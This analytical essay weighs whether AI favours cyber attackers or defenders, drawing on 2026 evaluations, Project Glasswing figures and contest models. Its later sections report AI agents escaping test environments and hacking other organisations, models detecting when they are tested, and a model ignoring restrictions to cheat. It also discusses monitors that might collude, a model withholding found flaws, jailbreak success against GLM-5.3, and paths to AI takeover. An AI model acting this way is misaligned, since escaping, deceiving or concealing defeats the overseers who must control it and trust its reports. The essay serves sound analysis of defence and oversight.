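Critics of the chess analogy reply that real conflicts give the cleverer side options that chess does not. titotal concedes the point, listing secret information, new technology and betrayal as advantages for the more intelligent side. In an odds game, both players see the whole board and know that a contest has begun. One of titotal's readers argues that a superintelligent system would not reveal itself until it had secured victory. The handicap in chess also stays fixed unless the players win material from each other, whereas a company or an army can recruit, buy and invent. Cortés, for example, gained most of his army after he landed.

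These options do not all favour the same side. Secrecy also protects a guard who sets his schedule by a private coin toss, and the persuasion experiments suggest that hiding has a drawback. Weaker parties can form alliances against a stronger one, and they have more reason to do so once they recognise the danger. titotal points out that an AI system caught early would face the world's armies while still depending on people for its electricity and servers. New technology is the hardest of the three to counter because it can change what counts as a resource, and nobody can estimate how many extra pieces would offset an opponent's ability to invent a new one.

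The reply therefore weakens titotal's estimate more than it weakens Barak and Edelman's argument. An inventor still has to run experiments, and a conspirator still has to guess how allies will behave. If those guesses are little better than chance when they look more than a few months ahead, secrecy and alliances help a clever planner less than the critics suppose.

### Evidence from forecasting

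Forecasting tournaments directly test how far ahead skilled people can predict events. In a study lasting about 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political predictions were little better than chance about five years ahead, which supports Barak and Edelman. But Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters", who did much better than other volunteers in a tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the superforecasters' predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers' predictions 100 days ahead. This suggests that a modest difference in skill between people can triple how far ahead they can make useful predictions, at least for questions that resolve within about a year.

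AI systems have been slower to excel at forecasting than at chess or persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the institute put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best language model at 0.101, so the model trailed the best people despite having read far more than any person.

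The institute also found that the models were improving steadily, fast enough to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, so that lead may already have gone. Barak and Edelman predict that scores will stop improving not far beyond the best human level, because the remaining error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, so a tie would not refute them. It would be strong evidence against them if the models passed superforecasters and kept improving at the same rate, on questions a year or more ahead as well as on shorter-range ones.

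The tournaments are a weaker test of the critics' reply, because their questions are about events that forecasters cannot influence. An adversary can choose plans that depend on few uncertain events, or can make an event more likely. For example, an adversary who wants a bank to fail could spread a rumour that starts a run on it.

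## Whether defenders with AI would keep parity

A bank that fears such a rumour can use AI too, for example to spot false posts early and answer them. According to Premise 5, defenders like this bank will gain less from AI than attackers, or cannot trust what they gain.

Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, gave a reason to expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers had already automated much of their work, since a program can launch an attack in milliseconds and infect millions of computers. Defenders still needed people to tell real attacks from false alarms, understand them and respond. Schneier thought defence lagged because of this human work, which AI could automate. He added that AI would probably also create imbalances that nobody could foresee.

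Some arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. If human thought takes up a fraction h of a task, and AI does that part s times as fast, the task takes

1 − h + h/s

of its old time. Suppose human thought accounts for 90% of a defender's time and 10% of an attacker's, and AI does it ten times as fast. The defender then needs 19% of the old time and the attacker 91%, so the defender gains far more.

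Those proportions fit a worm, but an attack on one chosen company used to be mostly human work. Defenders also spend much of their time waiting. A hospital that can restart a machine only on Sunday night must wait until then, however quickly AI writes the patch. Suppose human thought takes up 90% of the attacker's time but only half of the defender's. If AI does that thinking ten times faster, the attacker needs 19% of the old time and the defender 55%. Schneier's argument therefore holds for attacks that were already automatic in 2018, but the same reasoning can favor the attacker in attacks that AI is automating now.

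### A head start for defenders

Defenders may have a second advantage, because a developer can give them its strongest model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It considered existing safeguards too weak for a general release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

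Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws less quickly. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

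The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. The ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes over the previous eight weeks. Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that few flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details.

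These figures understate the repairs. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners repaired in their own products. Companies can patch quickly when they control the code, and Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and doubts that the rest were much use to them. But the number would also be low if defenders had used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

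The head start ends when attackers get such a model, which they can do as soon as a developer publishes an open-weight one that anyone can download, run and modify. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates how far these models trail in cyber ability. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached similar figures using attacks on simulated networks. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December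 2026, reports that the gap has broadly held.

Six months is a short time for fixing software. If defenders needed a month to find a flaw, a month to confirm and report it, two weeks to write a patch and three months to get it onto most users' machines, they would finish with two weeks to spare. Anyone who joined the programme two months late would not finish in time. The gap was even shorter for Mythos Preview, because Z.ai released the slightly weaker GLM-5.3 in August.

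Each new closed model gives defenders another head start, however, so the long-run outcome depends on whether they can clear their backlog of unpatched flaws. If they can, they will have fixed flaws months before attackers search for them with open-weight models. Otherwise, each new open-weight model will let attackers find some flaws that are still unpatched.

Patches can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to patches that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. For about $1,000 of computing, it could make a web page that read any visitor's files. A burst of patches therefore exposes people who have to wait for the update, while protecting those who update at once.

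Widespread access to GLM-5.3 has not caused a disaster so far. More than a month after its release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Many serious flaws then came to light in October, including the ones in PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he is more nervous but still expects expensive disruption that people will manage to get through. A few months is too short to be sure, since thieves may wait to use what they have stolen.

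### Equal access and unequal use

Even when both sides can get equally good models, defenders may face more conditions. Anthropic restricts some security work on its public models, and professionals who need to do that work must apply for an exemption. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that by October the company had merged its programmes for defenders into three levels of access. A criminal can download GLM-5.3 without applying. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get round its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too.

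A more basic problem is that most organisations do not use the defences already available. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Even businesses with a two-week policy could have been too slow for the PaperCut campaign, which began four days after the patch.

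Murphy and Stone attribute this only partly to laziness. While skilled attackers were scarce, a company of little interest to them could reasonably expect to be ignored, and companies tend to increase their security budgets only after an attack succeeds. Companies also rarely have to pay for the harm to other people. Suppose a theft of records would cost a clinic $1 million and its patients $5 million, and a defence that would prevent it costs $2 million. The clinic will not buy the defence, although it would prevent $6 million in losses. Tabarrok's rule that owners buy any defence worth its price therefore limits only the clinic's own losses.

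Slow organisations get some protection without any effort. Murphy and Stone note that a company using Apple's devices or Google's servers gets part of the benefit of those firms' security work, and the firewall that Microsoft turned on after Slammer protected people who had never heard of the worm. Organisations with old or custom-built software benefit less. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, observes that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. Against people who attack with AI, premise 5 is therefore doubtful for large technology companies and probably true of many organisations that depend on them.

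### Attackers can afford to fail

AI agents' mistakes usually hurt a defender more than an attacker. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that attackers are willing to fail repeatedly, because each attempt costs little and a few successes pay for many failures. If an attacker's agent breaks into 5% of the companies it targets, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. If a defender's agent breaks something in 5% of its repairs, it has less than a 5% chance of completing 60 repairs without breaking anything. The defender can test each repair before applying it, but testing takes time and often requires people.

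*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared AI attackers and defenders directly in 23 matches on a hacking-competition platform. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own while trying to break into the other team's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defence, both running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its team's computer, while the attacking agent had only the address of its target. Teams lost points if their services stopped working.

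| Result | Share of the 46 team results |
|---|---|
| The attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender also kept every service fully available | 23.9% |
| The defender did both, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

On the simplest comparison, defenders did much better than attackers, and the difference was statistically significant. Their lead disappeared when a defence also had to keep the services running to count as successful. Defending agents often caused outages by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Attackers had slightly higher success rates on the two stricter measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

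Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity, and as evidence against the view that AI inevitably favours attackers. The results do count against that view, but 46 are too few to establish near-parity. They calculate that the true gap between break-ins and patches that kept services running could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The attackers broke into 13 computers, and the defenders fully protected 7. The attackers didn't break into the other 26, even though the defenders had patched nothing or had let a service fail, so some of these computers probably escaped only because the attacker ran out of time.

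The conditions also differed from those in a real company. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and both sides used a model from 2025 that is far weaker than current ones. The defenders knew an attack was under way and could change anything on the machine immediately, whereas a hospital's security staff may need permission from several departments. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software, which they recommend to defenders. Still, the study found that more than half of the successful patches came with some loss of service, a drawback that Zhuo and colleagues treat only in theory.

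### When the attacker is the AI system

A head start helps defenders only if they have the strongest model, and they do not if that model is attacking them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web reports that it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as closed models released four to seven months before it. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so the attacker had the head start.

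The same would be true of any AI adversary that emerged inside a leading company, because a new model exists there before anyone outside can use it. The developer, however, can restrict the model's permissions, study it and switch it off. Training may also help. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer model was less likely to break out of a restricted environment in controlled tests. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Fewer escapes in tests are therefore weaker evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

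Christiano's worry about training also applies to AI systems used for defence. Suppose an AI system can attack faster than people can respond, so a company installs a second AI system as a monitor. To match the attacker's ability, the monitor would need similar training, so it might also seek influence, and overlook the attack or assist it. The company could add a third system to watch the second, but the same doubt applies to the third and any later ones.

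Two steps in this regress are open to question. First, a monitor does not always need to be as capable as the attacker, because some attacks have simple signs, such as a printing program trying to create an administrator account. Second, nobody knows how often training produces influence-seeking systems. Even if the monitor and the attacker both seek influence, they may want different things and have no reason to help each other, although copies of the same model might have one.

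The regress also treats trust as all or nothing, when what matters is how often all the monitors fail together. Suppose each of k monitors independently misses an attack with probability q, and that with probability s they share a flaw that makes every one of them miss it. The attack gets past them all with probability

s + (1 − s)q^k.

If each monitor has a 10% chance of failing (q) and the monitors share no flaw, the chance that three all fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance (s) of a shared flaw that makes every monitor fail, the chance that three all fail is about 5.1%, and with a hundred monitors it is still 5%. After the first few, adding monitors barely helps, and the company can reduce the risk much further only by making a shared flaw less likely.

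### Ways out of the regress

A defender can reduce s by choosing a monitor from a different developer than the attacker's, as Hugging Face did in effect when it used a Chinese model against an American one. The models may still share flaws, because developers train on much of the same material by similar methods. They may also have different flaws that are just as serious. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that when the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 in tests not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did it anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular advises organisations to test whether a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access. Using a different developer's model may also mean accepting a less capable monitor.

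Narrow tools avoid more of the problem. Cisco has released a set of models called Antares that only search code for flaws. A program that can only mark suspicious lines has little opportunity to gain influence, and its owner need not give it access to anything else. Zhuo and colleagues similarly propose that developers train attacking agents inside closed, audited test networks and pass the lessons on to agents that can only defend. But a narrow tool may understand too little to recognise an unfamiliar attack. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* adds that an attacker can fool a machine-learning defence by finding a flaw in how it works, or by sabotaging its development to create one. The Go-playing program KataGo, also a narrow system, had such a flaw.

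People can also use work from a system they do not trust if they can check it. The reviewers in Project Glasswing reproduced each flaw themselves, so they did not need to know the model's motives. Machine-checked proofs offer the same protection for the properties they cover. In both cases, finding the answer requires searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking it takes much less work.

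Such checks catch false reports but not omissions. If a model found 100 flaws, reported 99 and kept one for later, every report would pass. The 90.6% of confirmed findings therefore shows that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, and reveals nothing about what it left out. A defender can test for omissions by planting flaws and counting how many the model reports. If the model hides each flaw with probability w, the chance that it hides at least one of n planted flaws is

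1 − (1 − w)^n.

With 100 planted flaws, that probability is 63% if w is 1%, but only 1% if w is 0.01%. Even when a planted flaw goes unreported, the defender cannot easily tell whether the model hid it or missed it.

A dishonest model might also report all the planted flaws because it recognises them, which it could do by comparing the code with an original it remembers. In Irregular's tests, researchers inserted flaws into open-source code, and GLM-5.3 partly reconstructed the original from memory in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Planting flaws in private code avoids this problem. Having a second model from another developer search the same code also helps, since a flaw stays hidden only if both models leave it out.

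All of these checks take time. Anthropic now sends some findings to maintainers without having people review them first. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 findings they received and had confirmed only six, all of low severity. Human checking makes the defence subject to human limits again. That is acceptable for patches, proofs and permissions, because people can examine them before an attack starts. Human checking is much less useful for a monitor that has seconds to decide whether to cut a hospital off from the internet. The hospital can limit the harm from a wrong decision by allowing the monitor only to pause a connection until a person has looked at it, much as the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. This restriction would not protect the hospital if the monitor detected an attack and did nothing.

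## Whether parity would fail gradually or abruptly

If attackers gain more from AI than defenders, losses might rise slowly for years, which would leave time to respond. Or they might stay low until the attackers' lead passed some point, then rise almost all at once. Which happens depends partly on how much a small lead helps attackers.

### How decisive strength is

One common contest function gives the attacker's chance of winning as

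P = s^r / (s^r + 1),

where s is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, and r measures how decisive strength is.

| Attacker's relative strength (s) | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 39% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 61% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |

To raise its chance of success from 10% to 90%, an attacker has to multiply s^r by 81. At r = 1, its strength relative to the defender, s, has to grow 81-fold, but at r = 10 a 55% increase is enough. If s doubled every year, this would take more than six years at r = 1 and less than eight months at r = 10.

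A lottery with two players has an r of 1, because someone with twice as many tickets as the other wins two times in three. For baseball, r is about 2 if strength means runs scored, so a team that scores 10% more runs than its opponents wins about 55% of its games. For basketball, r is about 14, and a team that scores 10% more points wins nearly 80%. Basketball teams score far more often, which gives luck more chances to even out. In an auction, r is effectively infinite, since a bidder who offers one dollar more always wins.

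Phishing seems to have a low r, because a much better email persuades only a few more people in every hundred to click. Breaking a cipher is more like an auction, because a mathematician who is most of the way to a shortcut still can't read any messages, but may be able to read them all after finishing it.

For most of the conflicts that matter, nobody knows r. Estimating it requires data from many similar contests in which both sides' strength was measured beforehand. Sports leagues provide thousands, but there have been few wars between great powers and none between people and an AI system. Even for battles, Hwang finds no consensus about which formula is right, and compares several using data from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Some formulas depend on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than the ratio. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's strength by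 ten, so that an attacker who had 200 units against 100 now has 2,000 against 1,000. The ratio hasn't changed, so the formula above gives the same result. But if the outcome depends on the difference, and a lead of 100 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 1,000 gives more than 99.9%.

People also avoid fights they expect to lose, so many of the contests that happen are between near-equals. When s is 1, the chance is 50% whatever r is. A long record of parity between human opponents is therefore weak evidence of how defenders would do against an attacker twice as strong.

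Even if each contest is decisive, total losses may rise gradually, because some organisations are much better defended than others and would fall years later. This no longer holds if they all depend on the same system. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model financial institutions that share one AI model. Attacking the shared model takes the same resources however many institutions use it, but the damage grows with each one that joins, so the attacker ignores it until enough institutions depend on it, then prefers it to any other target. In their illustrative example, an attacker who wants money switches at 36 institutions, and one who wants disruption switches at five. A sector could therefore become a target without any attacker becoming stronger.

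### Many attempts and many steps

Repetition can also turn a gradual improvement into an abrupt one. An attacker who tries once will hardly notice if the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and then to 1%. Over 1,000 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 63% and then to nearly 100%.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose an attack always works on one hospital in a thousand and never works on the others. The average chance per attempt is 0.1%, but a thousand attempts on the same hospital are no more likely to succeed than one. Trying a thousand randomly chosen hospitals once each gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A single hospital may therefore be right to feel safe even though the attacker will probably succeed somewhere.

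Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. If the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure leads to a repair that makes the next attempt 1% less likely to succeed than the last, the chances add up to no more than 0.1% / 1%, or 10%. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding then stays below 10%, however many times it tries.

However, defenders can learn only from attempts they notice. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which staff from the US cybersecurity agency took control of networks at two organisations that run essential services. Only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Attackers also learn from failures, sometimes in private. The PaperCut agents tested their exploits on a practice network, where failed attempts gave the defenders no information.

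When an attack needs many successful steps in a row, its success rate can rise suddenly even without repetition. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps completes all of them 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see a large jump, and would miss that the model was already good at single steps and had become only slightly better at them.

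### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

In one AISI test, models attempt a 32-step break-in on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16 and never finished. The improvement therefore looks moderate when measured by average steps but abrupt when measured by completed attacks.

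The AI Security Institute then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

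The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to obtain the credentials of the main administrator of the network's research section. Both models succeeded every time, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The task was easier than a real attack because the safeguards were off and nobody was responding to alerts from the machines' automatic protection. The setup error in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. On the other hand, Zorz notes that the network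 had no real users and none of the old software that most companies have, both of which attackers often exploit.

Eleven successes in 11 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 76%. Even so, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was very large on this network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models and reports a smaller improvement on tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

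| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The odds of success rose about tenfold on the easy challenges and less than 2.5-fold on the medium ones. If the contest function applies, and GPT-6 Astra was stronger by the same factor on both, then r was more than twice as high for the easy challenges as for the medium ones. One new model can therefore overwhelm some defences, make moderate progress against others and leave the strongest intact.

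Past trends were enough to predict rapid progress, but not the month in which a model would breach a particular network. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI put the doubling time for this length at 8 months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. The two models succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

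### When a loss becomes permanent

O'Keefe argues that a temporary advantage is enough if the loser cannot recover. Tabarrok may be right that attack and defence return to balance in the long run, but that would not help people who have already lost control of their future. A brief advantage may also encourage an attack, since whoever has it may want to use it before it disappears. States have usually copied their rivals' weapons eventually, but O'Keefe suggests that an AI system could prevent this by keeping its inventions secret, relying on science that people do not understand, or building weapons that people cannot operate.

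The reply is that most past lapses were local and people could repair them. Restarting a machine removed Slammer, and exchanges cancelled the Flash Crash trades made at the most extreme prices. France lost its independence in 1940 and regained it four years later. In each case, recovery depended on something the damage had not reached, such as a clean copy of the software or an undefeated ally. Sometimes such things survive by luck. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped all but one of the servers that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. The remaining server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network.

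The reply is therefore strong for attacks with limited reach, but weaker for an attacker who also destroys the backups, as ransomware gangs already try to do, or who attacks all the potential helpers at once. The record of recoveries is also short. Even if 20% of serious lapses were permanent, there would be an 11% chance of recovering from ten in a row. If a serious lapse happens once every ten years on average, the chance of a permanent loss within a century is about 10% if 1% of lapses are permanent, and about 87% if 20% are.

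O'Keefe's argument also requires the advantage to last as long as the takeover does. Cortés needed two years, even with tens of thousands of allies. An AI system that had to build its own factories and power stations might need longer, giving people time to respond. It would need much less time if it could seize existing weapons. One reader of O'Keefe's essay points out that people can already make the planet unfit for present civilisation, and that the defence so far has been to persuade them not to. O'Keefe replies that it then matters whether people could keep AI systems from taking control of nuclear weapons. Control of those weapons is a better guide to the risk of a permanent loss than the average balance between attack and defence.

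### Models in which capability accumulates

In the best-known mathematical model of an arms race, by the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, each side arms in response to the other's weapons but is held back by the cost of its own. If the reactions are stronger than the restraint, both arsenals grow without limit. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the idea to AI-assisted attacks. Let a be the attacker's capability and D the defender's stock of prevention, meaning all the dangerous access that the defender has removed or made harder to exploit. They change over time according to

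da/dt = a(μe^(−θD) − δ)

dD/dt = π − ξa.

The attacker's capability, a, grows at a rate μ and decays at a rate δ. Prevention leaves less to exploit, which slows that growth by an amount that depends on θ. The defender adds prevention at a rate π, while each unit of the attacker's capability opens up new targets at a rate ξ. The two sides balance at only one point, where a = π/ξ, and this balance is unstable. On one side of a dividing line through that point, the attacker's capability shrinks towards nothing, while on the other, prevention runs out and the attacker's capability grows without limit.

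In this model, a tiny difference in starting position can decide the outcome long before the effect is visible. With Nagaraj and Lee's example numbers, a small departure from the balance doubles about every four units of time. Two societies that began 1% apart on opposite sides of the line could look much the same for a long while, even though one was already losing.

Their other main result compares the costs of two defences. Monitoring has to keep up with the attacker, so if it costs m a year now, the attacker's capability grows at a rate g and the defender discounts future costs at a rate i, its total cost is

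m / (i − g).

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, with m = 0.5 and i = 10%, the total cost of monitoring is 5 if the attacker does not improve, 10 if g is 5% and 50 if g is 9%. Removing a dangerous permission costs 2 however fast the attacker improves. They conclude that structural defences matter more the faster AI advances. They warn that the two measures serve different purposes, since monitoring limits repairable harm and removal prevents irreparable harm.

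The models leave out chance, include only one attacker and use invented numbers. More importantly, they assume the defender's capability does not improve. If AI made monitoring cheaper at a rate h each year, the total cost would be about m / (i − g + h), which stays at 5 when h equals g, however quickly the attacker improves. The cost of monitoring therefore rises in the models because they assume something close to premise 5, so the rise cannot be evidence for that premise. Removal has limits too, because a company can take away a printing program's administrator rights but can hardly take away its employees' email.

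In a further version, the attacker chooses how much to invest in its capability. Prevention then both blocks attacks and makes the investment less profitable. In the example, enough prevention cuts the attacker's investment by 98%. This is plausible for a state that pays for its own research, but much less so for a criminal who rents a general-purpose model, since the developer will keep improving the model for its other customers.

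### Signs to look for beforehand

Testers could estimate how decisive strength is by weakening the attacker. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 60% of runs, and halving its computing budget halves its strength. Its success rate would then fall to 43% if r = 1, and to about 0.1% if r = 10. After a drop as large as the second, the defender would have reason to worry that a modest improvement in the attacker could raise its success rate just as sharply. AISI already tests models with different budgets, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest budget on its weakly defended network. It also plans to add active defenders, which would allow testers to vary the defender's strength in the same way.

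Partial progress gives earlier warning than complete attacks. If models complete more steps of an attack each month but never finish one, the first complete attack may be close. A growing backlog of unpatched flaws, like the one from Anthropic's searches, corresponds in practice to a falling D in Nagaraj and Lee's model. Gradual failure is more likely if each loss stays within one organisation, which recovers in days. Abrupt failure is more likely, and could be hard to reverse, if many organisations that share a supplier fail on the same day or find in a drill that they cannot rebuild from their backups.

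A low count of past incidents is much less informative. Nagaraj and Lee point out that most recorded attacks come from criminals who want money and may avoid bringing down a whole system because that is expensive and attracts punishment. An attacker who wants to bring it down may cause no incidents until the attack that succeeds. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend tests that assume the system has failed and work backwards to what an attacker would have needed to do.
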